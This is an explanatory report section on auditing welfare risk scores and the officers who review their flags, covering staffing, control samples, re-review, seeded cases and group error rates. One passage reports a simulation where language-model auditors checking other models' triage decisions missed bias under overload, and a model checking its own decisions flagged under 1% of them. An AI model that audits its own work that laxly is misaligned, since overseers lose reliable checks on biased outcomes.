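The invented agency would need about seven full-time officers to review its 5,000 flags if each review took two hours. Two hours is probably optimistic, because figures from a large British programme suggest that a full review of a benefit claim takes five to ten hours. An agency with too few officers has to rush reviews, flag fewer people or leave some flags unreviewed, and each choice affects different claimants.

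### Hours and officers

A full-time officer has perhaps 1,500 hours a year for casework, after leave, sickness, training and meetings. An officer can read a file, compare it with the score and write down reasons in two hours, unless they have to chase an employer for a letter. At that pace, 5,000 flags take 10,000 hours, or a year's work for about 6.7 officers.

If the agency has only four officers, they have 6,000 hours between them. To review every flag, they would have to cut the time spent on each one to 1.2 hours. An auditor could find this change only in the time logs.

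A careful agency also needs officers to review a random control sample, and it may want a second officer to look at each flag that the first one upholds.

| Task | Cases | Hours | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every flag | 5,000 | 10,000 | 6.7 |
| Examine a random control sample | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| Give upheld flags to a second officer | 2,800 | 5,600 | 3.7 |
| Total | | 17,600 | 11.7 |

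The control sample is the only item in the table that can reveal missed cases, but a manager who has to save money will be tempted to cut it because it takes so long to find each error. Reviewing the flagged claims takes ten hours per error. Only about 2% of randomly chosen claims contain an error, so reviewing the control sample would find about 20 errors, at 100 hours each.

### How long a real review takes

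In DWP's Targeted Case Reviews, staff check existing Universal Credit claims for mistakes and fraud. The programme started with seven people in February 2022 and had 3,100 DWP staff by April 2024, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*. To expand further without putting pressure on its services, the department hired a contractor, TP (formerly Teleperformance), which had about 2,600 full-time reviewers by January 2025.

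DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports 923,630 reviews in 2024–25 and a target of 5,930 full-time reviewers by the end of that year. If 3,100 reviewers had worked all year, at 1,500 hours each, a review would have taken about five hours of staff time. With 5,930 reviewers from the start, it would have taken nearly ten. The true figure is probably in between.

These reviews cover a whole claim, and many of the staff must have been new, so an experienced officer should be able to check a single flag faster. But the invented agency would need 17 officers at five hours per flag, and 33 at ten hours.

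DWP can afford so many reviewers because it expects them to save money. It estimates savings of £901 million from errors found in 2024–25, including future overpayments it believes it prevented. That is about £975 per review, or roughly £100 to £195 per hour of staff time, which is probably well above the cost of employing a reviewer. Clearing a false flag saves no money, so an agency that justifies its staffing by savings has little financial reason to spend longer on honest claimants.

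### How staffing decides who is flagged

An agency with too few officers can raise its threshold instead of rushing the reviews. Four officers spending two hours on each file can review 3,000 claims, so the agency could flag only the 3,000 with the highest scores. The next table assumes that errors are more common at higher scores and that officers find every error in the files they review.

| Officers | Flags they can review | Errors found | False flags | Precision | Detection rate |
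|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,000 | 750 | 2,250 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 6.7 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 7,500 | 1,200 | 6,300 | 16% | 60% |

If the agency had seven officers, one of them would go through the bank statements of the claimant with the 4,000th-highest score. If it had four, nobody would look at her claim, even though the model and the claim would be the same.

Cutting the number of officers from 6.7 to four spares 1,750 honest people an examination but misses 250 more errors. It also raises precision from 20% to 25%, so a manager who watched only precision might think the model had improved. Precision figures from different years are therefore hard to compare unless the agency also publishes how many cases it flagged.

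DWP's reviews show a similar pattern, although the department did not choose the claims with algorithmic risk scores. The share of reviews that found something wrong fell from 32% in 2022–23 to 24% the next year and 20% in 2024–25, as the number of reviews grew from 24,180 to 923,630. The larger programme may have reached claims that were less suspicious, or new reviewers may have missed more.

The second explanation is worth considering because in 2024–25 DWP also tested a random sample of claims for its annual fraud statistics and found 24% of them incorrect, more than the targeted reviews found. The department told the National Audit Office that the two figures are not really comparable, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for larger ones. Recounting the sample with a higher minimum would show how much of the gap is due to the different thresholds.

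The thresholds in Spain's VioGén system deliberately reflect police resources. Operational pressure can also lower a threshold. British police use facial recognition software to compare pictures of unknown people with custody photographs. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found that the software gave more false matches for some demographic groups at the threshold then in use.

The police raised the threshold, which reduced both false matches and successful ones. They lowered it again in November 2024 after feedback from forces, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Presumably the forces worried more about losing leads than about checking extra false matches.

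### What happens when the queue is too long

An agency may also keep its threshold and two-hour reviews and let the queue grow. Four officers would then review 3,000 of the 5,000 flags in a year.

In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026), Arslan simulated an overload of this kind. Every participant, including the auditors, was a copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. The simulated patients needed scarce hospital beds and came in pairs that had identical medical needs but differed in something irrelevant, such as nationality or religion. Arslan counted it as bias if the two patients in a pair had different outcomes.

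Some of the models assessed patients, others allocated beds, and two audited the allocations. The auditors could review every case in half of the runs, but in the rest they were overloaded and could do only one review per simulation step. Arslan later repeated the overloaded runs with a queue ordered by risk, so the auditors started with patients who had been refused a bed and decisions whose stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute.

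| | No limit on reviews | Overloaded, in order of arrival | Overloaded, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 100% | 65.6% | 91.7% |
| Bias caught in the cases reviewed | 81.6% | 85.7% | about 86% |
| Bias that nobody caught | 18.4% | 43.8% | 20.8% |

The overloaded auditors judged the cases they saw about as well as the others did, but they missed more bias because they never reached a third of the cases. Putting the riskiest cases first recovered much of the lost coverage. It also seemed to reduce undetected bias, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.092).

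The percentages are consistent with totals of only 32 biased outcomes in the overloaded runs and 24 in the repeat, so a few cases could change them substantially. Applying the result to officials is a bigger problem, because Arslan limited the number of reviews but not the effort put into each one. Officers with 72 minutes for a two-hour file have to hurry, but a language model does not hurry when the queue is long, so the simulation cannot show how hurrying affects officers' judgment. Arslan had expected overload to make judgment worse, partly because of earlier research on human auditors under time pressure.

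The simulation also tested a cheaper arrangement in which one model checked its own decisions. It flagged well under 1% of them, whereas separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule they applied. Some of the auditors' flags may have been wrong, but the self-check flagged too few decisions to be of much use.

Ordering the queue by risk helps whoever the reviewers are. The invented agency's four officers can reach 3,000 of the 5,000 flagged files. They would find about 600 errors if they took the files in order of arrival, and 750 if they started with the highest scores. To find 750 by reviewing all 5,000 files, they would have to catch three-quarters of the errors while spending only 72 minutes on each file, without wrongly stopping more payments to honest people.

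The agency must also decide whether to keep paying the 2,000 claimants whom the officers do not reach. If it does, it loses some money on the 250 claims with errors. If it suspends payments until an officer is free, 1,750 people with correct claims go without money because of a staff shortage. Each suspension could also count as a solely automated decision under the ICO's reasoning about frozen bank accounts.

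### When more auditing means less work

Auditing extra cases can save more time than it takes. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), Deng studied payment systems that approve low-scoring transactions automatically and send doubtful ones to analysts. Under Deng's rule, a company may automate approval for a range of scores only if random audits give strong enough evidence that fraud in that range is below a set limit. Until then, analysts have to review every transaction in the range. Each audit takes one review now, but it adds to the evidence that may later let the company approve many transactions without review.

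Deng tested this on several sets of past transactions. For IEEE-CIS, an online shopping dataset, the limit was 2% fraud among approved transactions, and each audit result took three days to arrive. The audit rates and totals in the table come from the study, and the split between the two kinds of review is calculated from them.

| Share of automated transactions audited | Reviewed because evidence did not support automation | Audits of automated transactions | Total human review |
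|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% meant auditing another 4.7% of all transactions, but with better evidence the company could remove 8.5% from ordinary review. Overall, analysts had 3,800 fewer transactions to look at for every 100,000. Above 10%, the company already had most of the evidence it needed, so further audits mainly added work.

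The best audit rate depends on the data. In two other datasets, a rate of 20% gave the lowest workload of any rate tested when audit results arrived immediately. Workload also varies over time. In a dataset of European card payments, analysts had to review 46% of transactions on average, but all of them in at least one period in 20. A company that hired only enough analysts for the average would have had far too few in those periods.

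The savings also depend on how much the fraud rate changes. When Deng allowed for the rate to rise each day by 2.5% of the permitted limit, the share of IEEE-CIS transactions that the company could automate fell from 84.4% to 5.4%. All the audits were simulations on old data, and Deng counted the reviews but didn't measure how long they would take.

On IEEE-CIS the savings came entirely from automatic approvals, because the evidence never justified blocking transactions automatically. An agency whose officers read every application might also save time by approving some automatically. The invented benefits agency already pays its 95,000 unflagged claims without a review, so a control sample adds to its workload. The sample would save time only if its results allowed the agency to skip more than 1,000 reviews of flagged claims.

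### Fewer officers and more cases

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff and contractors for it (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026). Rojas was speaking about AI tasks in general. He wanted software agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them work without a person only if the agency had good risk management and secure networks. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop.

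Rojas gave no figures, and his remark is not evidence that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about farmers or food aid. A lack of staff would not remove the department's duty under memorandum M-25-21 to maintain human oversight of high-impact systems.

The British government intends to make the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) the anti-money-laundering supervisor for lawyers, accountants, and trust and company service providers, which would add about 60,000 firms to its caseload. The FCA already regulates the conduct of about 35,500, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*. In its work programme for 2026/27, the FCA promises "tight control" of headcount and raises its budget for core work by 1%, a cut in real terms. It plans to have generative AI review documents from firms and to concentrate its money-laundering checks on firms it considers higher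 risk.

The total number of firms would be about 2.7 times as large, but the workload may grow by less, since a small accountancy practice should need less supervision than a bank. To be much use for choosing among these firms, a score would have to rank them by how serious their problems are, rather than only predict whether they had broken a rule. PYMNTS cites FTI Consulting figures showing that only 24% of accountancy firms and 29% of legal firms assessed in 2024–25 fully complied with money-laundering rules. If those firms are at all typical, an inspector who picked firms at random could find something wrong in most of them.

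Limited coverage is normal in inspection work. PYMNTS also reports that the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation oversees about 2,755 banks and conducted about 825 consumer compliance examinations in 2025. If it spread those examinations evenly, it would examine each bank about once every three years.

### Training reviewers

Extra officers will not help much if they do not understand what the computer's output means. In British policing, a facial recognition match is a lead, and investigators must find other evidence before they act on it. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, issued by the police inspectorate HMICFRS in November 2026, reports that investigators did not always receive the training they needed. Some less experienced ones did not understand that they had to corroborate a match.

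The inspectors also found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

Biometric Update describes a Home Office survey of 779 people who use the national police database. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the results may not represent the rest.

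The existing training is mostly for the operators who run the searches. But investigators decide what to do about a match, and the less experienced ones are more likely to request a search. An agency would make the same mistake if it trained its analysts to use a risk score but sent only a short email to the officers who review the flags.

Training takes little time compared with the reviews themselves. A day a year for seven officers uses about 50 of the invented agency's staff hours, enough time to review 25 files. Even if training does not eliminate automation bias, it should be able to teach officers that a match or a flag is not proof.

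### Who can audit the reviewers?

Police forces in England and Wales are supposed to audit 1% of their facial recognition records. The figures that LBC reports, from the National Police Chiefs' Council, add up to 43 forces:

- 2 audited the required number
- 10 audited more than they had to
- 7 had not appointed an auditor
- 2 had an auditor who could not access the police database
- 22 sent in no return or an incomplete one

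Only 12 of the 43 forces could show that they had done the audit. British law enforcement bodies make more than 300,000 searches a year, so auditing 1% means checking about 3,000. Even at two hours each, that would take only four full-time people for the whole country, so a shortage of hours does not explain the result very well. Several forces had not given anyone the job, or had given it to someone who could not open the records.

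There are also few outside auditors for the number of systems. The ICO audited five police forces in about a year, according to its *Facial recognition in policing*. At that pace, it would need more than eight years to audit all 43 forces. Its staff reviewed policies, interviewed people, inspected records and watched demonstrations, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. They made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part.

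These audits covered data protection, while the National Physical Laboratory measured the software's error rates. An oversight body without its own specialists can sometimes rely on a technical institute for such tests, if the institute can get access to the software.

The National Audit Office also works with small teams. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* lists a study team of three people working under a director. They examined DWP's entire effort against overpayments, including thousands of case reviewers, one machine learning model in use and four more in development. Unnamed specialists may have helped, but a team that small could not re-examine many claims itself.

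The EU's first official evaluation of the GDPR, in 2020, noted that data-protection authorities' work had increased significantly. It also found that the authorities' staff, technology and funding differed between countries, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA).

A body that audits a risk score needs a statistician who can draw a sample from the agency's database and work out what the model missed. It also needs people who know the benefit rules well enough to decide whether each claim in the sample was correct. It can find statisticians at universities and other public bodies, but most people who know the rules that well probably work for the agency under audit.

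## How can a public body audit the score and the officers' review together?

A public body can audit the score and the officers' review together by following cases from the model to the final outcome and independently examining some of them at each stage. The European Data Protection Board's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024) likewise recommends inspecting a system as an organisation actually uses it.

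The procedure has nine steps, and the invented agency can illustrate most of them. It flagged 5,000 of its 100,000 claims, but 4,000 of the flags were false, and another 1,000 claims with errors went unflagged. The auditors don't know how many flags are false or how many errors the model missed, so they have to estimate both.

### 1. Define the decision and the harm

The auditors start by writing down what the agency decides and who a mistake can hurt. Here, an honest claimant can lose money, or the agency can keep paying a claim that contains an error. The auditors should count these two harms separately, because officers can reduce one by letting the other grow.

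They should also agree on limits before they see any results, for example that officers must clear at least 80% of false flags. Otherwise the agency can call any result acceptable. This step takes no technical knowledge. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the innovation lab of Norway's audit office, suggests asking whether the agency had a clear goal when it introduced the system.

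### 2. Check what the model learned to predict

A model predicts a field in the agency's records, and that field may poorly match the harm the agency wants to prevent. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a case where the mismatch was large. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas, which later audited VioGén, examined a Latin American government's system for finding children whose rights were at risk. The model scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables and suggested alerts for the top 5%.

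The developers tested five possible targets. They chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family, because the model could predict that best. But many children suffer severe abuses of their rights without entering such a programme. The programme may have no room, a judge may decide against it, or the agency may never hear about the child. The model therefore found children who resembled the agency's past caseload, and was least useful for those the agency had always overlooked.

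The system's advertised measure of accuracy, an area under the curve of 0.94, looked excellent, but at the alert threshold it detected 73% of the children who were separated from their families. About 3 in 1,000 children were separated. If these rates held for all 3.9 million children, the model would flag 195,000, of whom about 8,500 would be separated, and it would miss another 3,200 who would be separated. Flagged children would be separated at nearly 15 times the rate of children chosen at random, so the model was good at predicting what the agency would do, but it was much less clear that it could predict which children needed help.

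The auditors also found that the model scored children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, although the developers had left both groups out of training and testing, so nobody could say how accurate the scores were for them. Outsiders can't check any of these findings, because the summary comes from the auditors themselves and doesn't name the country or the client.

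Child protection records have the selective-labels problem described earlier, and retraining a model on them can reinforce its earlier selections. Suppose two towns, North and South, have 10,000 benefit claims each, and 200 in each town contain errors. The old model flagged 900 claims from North and 100 from South, and officers found errors in 10% of the flagged claims from each town, so the records now contain 90 errors from North and 10 from South. If the developers treat unexamined claims as correct, the new model will learn that errors are nine times as common in North. It will then flag even more claims there, and next year's records will seem to confirm its predictions.

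Beckstrom recommends testing a model on different data from the data used to build it, because otherwise it will look more accurate than it is. This is good advice, but it doesn't solve selective labels if the old model selected the files in both sets. The auditors should ask how the developers treated unexamined cases and whether any of the training cases were selected at random.

### 3. Draw a random control sample

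A random control sample shows how many cases the model missed. Since officers already examine every flagged claim, the auditors can draw the whole sample from the 95,000 unflagged ones. They should choose the claims by computer and keep the list so nobody can swap out an awkward file. Each sampled claim needs the same scrutiny as a flagged one, including requests for bank statements if officers normally make them.

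Suppose they examine 1,000 unflagged claims and find ten errors. That is 1%, which suggests about 950 missed cases. Another 1,000 claims might have contained seven errors or 14, so the auditors should also report a range. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48% to 1.83%, or roughly 450 to 1,750 missed cases. (If auditors repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true figure.)

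If the flagged claims contain 1,000 errors, this range means the model's detection rate could be anywhere from 36% (1,000 out of 2,750) to 69% (1,000 out of 1,450). A sample of 4,000 claims with 40 errors would narrow the estimate to between about 680 and 1,290 missed cases. Halving the uncertainty requires checking about four times as many claims.

A sample can contain no errors even when there are errors among the claims it was drawn from. If 1% of unflagged claims contained an error, auditors who examined 300 of them would still have about a 5% chance of finding none, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but 1% of 95,000 is 950 people. When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is approximately three divided by the number of cases examined.

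A manager may prefer to look just below the threshold, where errors are more common. In the earlier staffing example, the 2,500 claims just below the threshold contained 200 errors. If the auditors took half of their 1,000 claims from this group, they would find about 44 errors instead of ten or eleven. But their estimate of all missed cases would be less precise. The margin of error would grow from about 590 to 750 either way, because most missed cases are among the 92,500 claims with lower scores, and the auditors would now check only 500 of those.

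### 4. Review files again without the score

In a blind re-review, a second officer decides a case without seeing the score or the first decision. The auditors should mix flagged and unflagged files, because an officer who knows that every file was flagged knows something about the scores.

Suppose a colleague of the first officer re-reviews each of 200 files the agency flagged. The first officers cut payments in 96 files. The second officers also cut payments in 96, but only 51 files were cut by both. Both officers clear another 59, so they agree on 110 of the 200 files, or 55%.

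This sounds better than it is. Each side cuts payments in 48% of files and clears 52%, so if both had decided by lot at those rates, they would have agreed about half the time (0.48 × 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.50). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between reviewers, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.55 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.10

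Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. At 0.10, a claimant's outcome depends largely on who reviews the file. Correcting for chance agreement is even more important for unflagged claims, where errors are rare. Two reviewers who each marked 2% of files as wrong at random would agree on 96% of all files, but their kappa would be zero.

A high kappa between the score and the officers doesn't prove that the officers are right, because both can make the same mistake. The auditors should therefore send the cases where they disagree, and some where they agree, to a panel that can collect new evidence.

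### 5. Plant cases with known answers

Seeded cases measure officers' accuracy directly. The auditors can take closed files where the truth eventually became clear, change the identifying details and add them to the normal queue. The seeded cases need to include both false flags and correct ones, because an officer who cleared everything would catch every false flag. Officers should know that the agency does this, but not which files are tests. The agency must also ensure that a test file can't trigger a real letter or payment.

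If the officers clear 120 of 200 seeded false flags, their hit rate is 60%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 53% and 67%. Suppose they also wrongly clear 40 of 200 correct flags, or 20%. These figures describe the office as a whole. If seven officers share the false flags equally, each gets about 29, and the margin of error for one officer is about 18 points, which is too wide to justify disciplining anyone.

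The same method can test the people who examine the control sample. If they find only 80% of the errors planted in unflagged files, the sample contains an estimated 12.5 real errors rather than the ten they found, and the estimate of missed cases rises from 950 to about 1,190.

The main difficulty is making the tests realistic. If the employer's letter is on top of every test file, officers will look better at reviewing cases than they are. The ICO's AI audit toolkit includes a related test, in which an organisation sends itself dummy data rights requests and measures how well staff handle them.

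### 6. Compare error rates by group at every stage

Suppose the agency has two groups of 10,000 honest claimants, and both the model and the officers make more mistakes about group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 300 (3%) | 600 (6%) |
| Cleared by officers | 240 (80% of flags) | 360 (60% of flags) |
| Honest claimants who lose money | 60 | 240 |

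The model flags honest people in group B twice as often as honest people in group A, and officers fail to clear the wrongly flagged people in group B twice as often. As a result, honest people in group B are four times as likely to lose money. An audit of the model alone or the officers alone would find only a twofold gap.

The *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* from Riksrevisjonen, Norway's audit office, uses comparisons of this kind, such as how many women a system wrongly selects for a check compared with men. Riksrevisjonen does not accept that a model is fair merely because it doesn't use protected characteristics. The child-welfare audit supports this position, since indigenous children received higher predicted risk than other children even though the developers had left out indigenous status.

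In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) shows how much an overall comparison can hide. She audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record paired a candidate with a vacancy.

The process had seven stages. An employer submitted a vacancy, the agency assigned it to an analyst, and the analyst chose search terms. A commercial platform called TalentClue then searched the candidate database and returned matching profiles. The analyst made a shortlist, and the employer chose from it.

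Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share of candidates who reached the shortlist was less reassuring, and an audit that compared only registrations and hires would have missed it.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
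| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, though EU and Spanish law set no equivalent threshold. By this benchmark, women were at a disadvantage in middle-salary and full-time jobs. In real estate and architecture, they made up 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

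The benchmark can also miss a disadvantage that builds up across stages. If a group's selection rate is 90% of another's at each of three stages, every stage passes, but the group's overall rate is only 73% of the other's.

There were also gaps by origin and age. The shortlisting rate was 5.80% for candidates from other EU countries and 10.27% for Spanish candidates. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the local labour force but did not appear in the data. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them while cleaning the data.

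These gaps don't prove discrimination, because the data contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience and the audit therefore couldn't compare equally qualified people. The finding of equal hiring is also less certain than it looks, because Barcelona Activa did not systematically record what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer. Men's shortlisting rate was 11.89% overall but below 9.5% in every salary band, which presumably means many records had no salary. The results by salary may therefore not represent the whole process.

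Galdón-Clavell also couldn't tell whether the platform or the analysts caused the gaps. The owner did not disclose how the platform matched or ranked people. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, which search terms they used, or why they rejected a profile. A benefits agency would have the same problem if it recorded only its final decisions.

### 7. Read the override log

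The override log becomes much more useful once the auditors have results from seeded cases. Suppose the invented agency's log shows that officers cleared 2,600 of the 5,000 flags, or 52%. The seeded cases supplied the clearance rates, 60% for false flags and 20% for correct ones, so the auditors can now solve the earlier override-rate equation for the missing number:

share of false flags = (0.52 − 0.20) ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.80

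The method gives the right answer here, but it is imprecise. Moving the 60% up or down by its 7-point margin gives results anywhere from 68% to 97%. The auditors should compare the result with what the panel found in the re-reviewed files. If the two differ, the test cases may have been too easy.

They can then put the model and the officers in one table.

| What the agency did | Error in the claim | Nothing wrong |
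|---|---|---|
| Did not flag the claim | 1,000 | 94,000 |
| Flagged it, then cleared it | 200 | 2,400 |
| Flagged it, then cut payments | 800 | 1,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 |

The model detects 50% of the errors, but the agency corrects only 40% of them, because officers clear some correct flags. The agency also cuts payments to 2,400 people, two-thirds of whom have done nothing wrong. If it counted every cut as a correct flag, as DWP counts refusals for its advances model, it would report a precision of 48% instead of the true 20%.

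Auditors can also use the log to choose which files to re-review next. If one team clears far fewer flags than another with similar files, or if clearances fall after managers raise a target, the auditors should re-review more of the affected files.

### 8. Follow what happens afterwards

Some mistakes become visible only later, when a claimant wins an appeal or an officer finds a large overpayment on a claim that a colleague had cleared. The auditors should follow every case for the same length of time, such as a year. Appeals alone are a poor guide because many people with a good case never appeal.

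Records from outside the agency are especially valuable, as hospital visits were in the Colorado trial. They may be the only practical option when the harm is rare. At the rates reported for the Latin American system, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged children would include only about one who was later separated from the family. Measuring this well would require a very large sample, whereas hospital or school records could cover everyone. An agency would still have to show that it could link these records lawfully and safely.

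Results can also change from year to year. At Barcelona Activa, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates fell from around 18% to 9% over the same period, and Galdón-Clavell couldn't determine whether the process had become fairer. The lower overall rate doesn't seem to fully explain the narrower gap, because the gap also shrank as a share of that rate, from over a third to about a seventh. Either way, audits in 2017 and 2022 would have reached very different conclusions, so an agency should repeat the main measurements regularly, even if it has changed nothing itself.

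### 9. Report the results and compel changes

The final report should give the number of people harmed at each stage, with the ranges, and name an official who must fix each fault by a set date. The agency also has to correct the individual cases in which the auditors found mistakes. The ICO's toolkit also covers whether an organisation that finds a wrong decision has checked if the same fault affected anyone else. For example, if a payroll error produced a false flag, the agency should check other claimants with the same employer.

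A good audit can also go unpublished. Eticas delivered the child-welfare report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard can't say whether the government adopted any of the recommendations, and they assume the system is still scoring children. They found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years.

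Auditors should therefore agree before they start on publication and on what will happen if the agency exceeds a limit from the first step. For example, the agency could agree to stop cutting payments on flagged claims until a second officer has checked them. Agreeing on the consequences is especially important if the auditors cannot order changes themselves.

### The guides that public auditors use

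Public auditors already have guides to much of this work, but they cover management and documents better than how to measure officers' mistakes. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a shared handbook, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, in November 2020 and updated it in 2023. The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, describes the handbook as the first internationally agreed guide of its kind. The handbook contains a catalogue of audit questions and comes with a spreadsheet.

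Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) lists the main problems identified in the handbook. Developers tend to improve a numerical measure of performance and neglect fairness, transparency and the law. The model's users may not tell the developers what they need. Agencies may also buy a model from a contractor without knowing how to maintain it.

The NAO thinks auditors need to understand common programming languages and the basics of cloud computing, but Beckstrom compares much of the work to auditing any other project, if the agency has good documentation and staff who understand the model. Both can be right, since checking whether an agency has a maintenance plan takes less expertise than rebuilding its model.

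Riksrevisjonen combines questions from the handbook with others from a 2021 Dutch framework, which also covers simpler systems. Its auditors rate each answer low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and turn the total into a percentage for each principle, such as privacy or equal treatment. An agency with six high ratings and four medium ones on a principle would get 80%. The percentage is useful for finding weak management, but it is not an error rate. The questions cover documentation, monitoring and people's right to demand human intervention, but not how often staff catch a wrong output.

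The ICO's toolkit lists controls, the risks they address and the evidence an auditor should request. Auditors use documents, interviews and tests, then rate each control from green to red and prioritise their recommendations. For a purchased system, they check whether the buyer decided in advance how much inaccuracy it would accept. They also look for random quality checks and for trials in "ghost mode", in which the system runs without affecting real decisions. These checks and trials are similar to the sampling described above, but the toolkit is mainly for checking compliance with data-protection law. Its controls still refer to Article 22, which Britain has since replaced.

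In the largest joint exercise so far, 12 audit offices compared how well governments had prepared for AI, but did not test whether particular systems gave correct results. *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from EUROSAI, the European organisation of public audit institutions, covers their work between May 2024 and December 2025. The offices used more than 92 questions on nine topics, including budgets, security and staff.

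All the countries reported a shortage of AI experts. Each had a body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published guidelines. Governments didn't consistently monitor their AI projects, and they often measured efficiency more than the quality of the service or the model's performance. If agencies don't collect data on quality and performance, outside auditors will have to produce it while facing the same shortage of experts.

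### Cost, intrusion and missing data

Random sampling takes many staff hours for each error it finds, as the earlier staffing figures showed. It also burdens people who aren't suspected of anything. In the sample of 1,000 unflagged claims, 990 people have to prove that their claims are correct because they were selected at random.

The agency can reduce the burden by starting with records it already holds, continuing to pay people during the check and telling them that it chose them at random. It can't leave out people who don't reply, because if 100 of the 1,000 people don't answer and the examiners find ten errors among the rest, the true number could be anything from 10 to 110. For a benefit claim, a polite request for documents seems a reasonable burden if it helps the agency learn what the model misses. Sending an investigator to the homes of randomly chosen families would be much harder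 to defend.

To compare groups, agencies need information that they often lack or prefer not to hold. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24.0% of the Barcelona records had no gender and 14.5% had no country of origin. The gender figure seems inconsistent with her count of more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which together make up nearly all of the 497,000, so it may refer to candidates' profiles instead. Migrant children were probably underrepresented in the Latin American system because many had no national identification number, so the people most likely to be missing from the data may also be among those at greatest risk.

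The child-welfare auditors recommended collecting indigenous and migrant status only for evaluation. A benefits agency could do the same and keep this information away from the model and the officers. Some claimants will reasonably doubt that the agency will keep it separate, especially if it has treated their group badly before.

Small groups are hard to assess even with complete records. Barcelona's data had only 285 entries for non-binary candidates, and about ten of them (3.5%) led to a shortlist, compared with 11.89% for men. A gap this large would be unlikely to occur by chance if the entries were independent, but the same person can appear in several entries, which weakens the evidence. An agency could combine several years of data to get larger numbers, but it may have changed the model during that time.

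## What have audits of welfare risk scores found?

Audits of welfare risk scores have repeatedly found that the scores flag some groups more than others, but they have rarely measured whether officers correct the mistakes. The best figure on officers comes from Michigan, where a state agency under legal pressure re-examined its own fraud findings. Roughly 44% of the about 22,600 findings that involved staff in some way turned out to be wrong.

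Neil Couling, who led DWP's work on fraud, told MPs at a Public Accounts Committee hearing that Australia, the Netherlands and Spain had got into "a bit of a mess" with systems of this kind, and that his own department always keeps a human involved in the decision (*Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). Australia did take its officers out of most cases. But Dutch officials reviewed the claims their model selected, and the result was still a national scandal, so human involvement can't be enough by itself.

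### Britain's model for Universal Credit advances

The National Audit Office has looked at DWP's advances model in its audits of the department's accounts and in its wider work on overpayments. The model picks out requests for an employee to check before payment.

One of its earlier reports, which UKAuthority summarised, said that DWP had tight governance but little ability to test for unfairness. Claimants did not always answer the optional questions about their background, and DWP kept personal data separate on its analytical platforms for security. The department was already running a weekly fairness analysis because it had some evidence of bias against older claimants.

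MPs on the Public Accounts Committee recommended that DWP's annual reports consider how many legitimate claims its models had delayed or reduced, and whether this affected specific groups, according to PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims*. They also complained that DWP had not told the public how many requests for advances an algorithm had reviewed.

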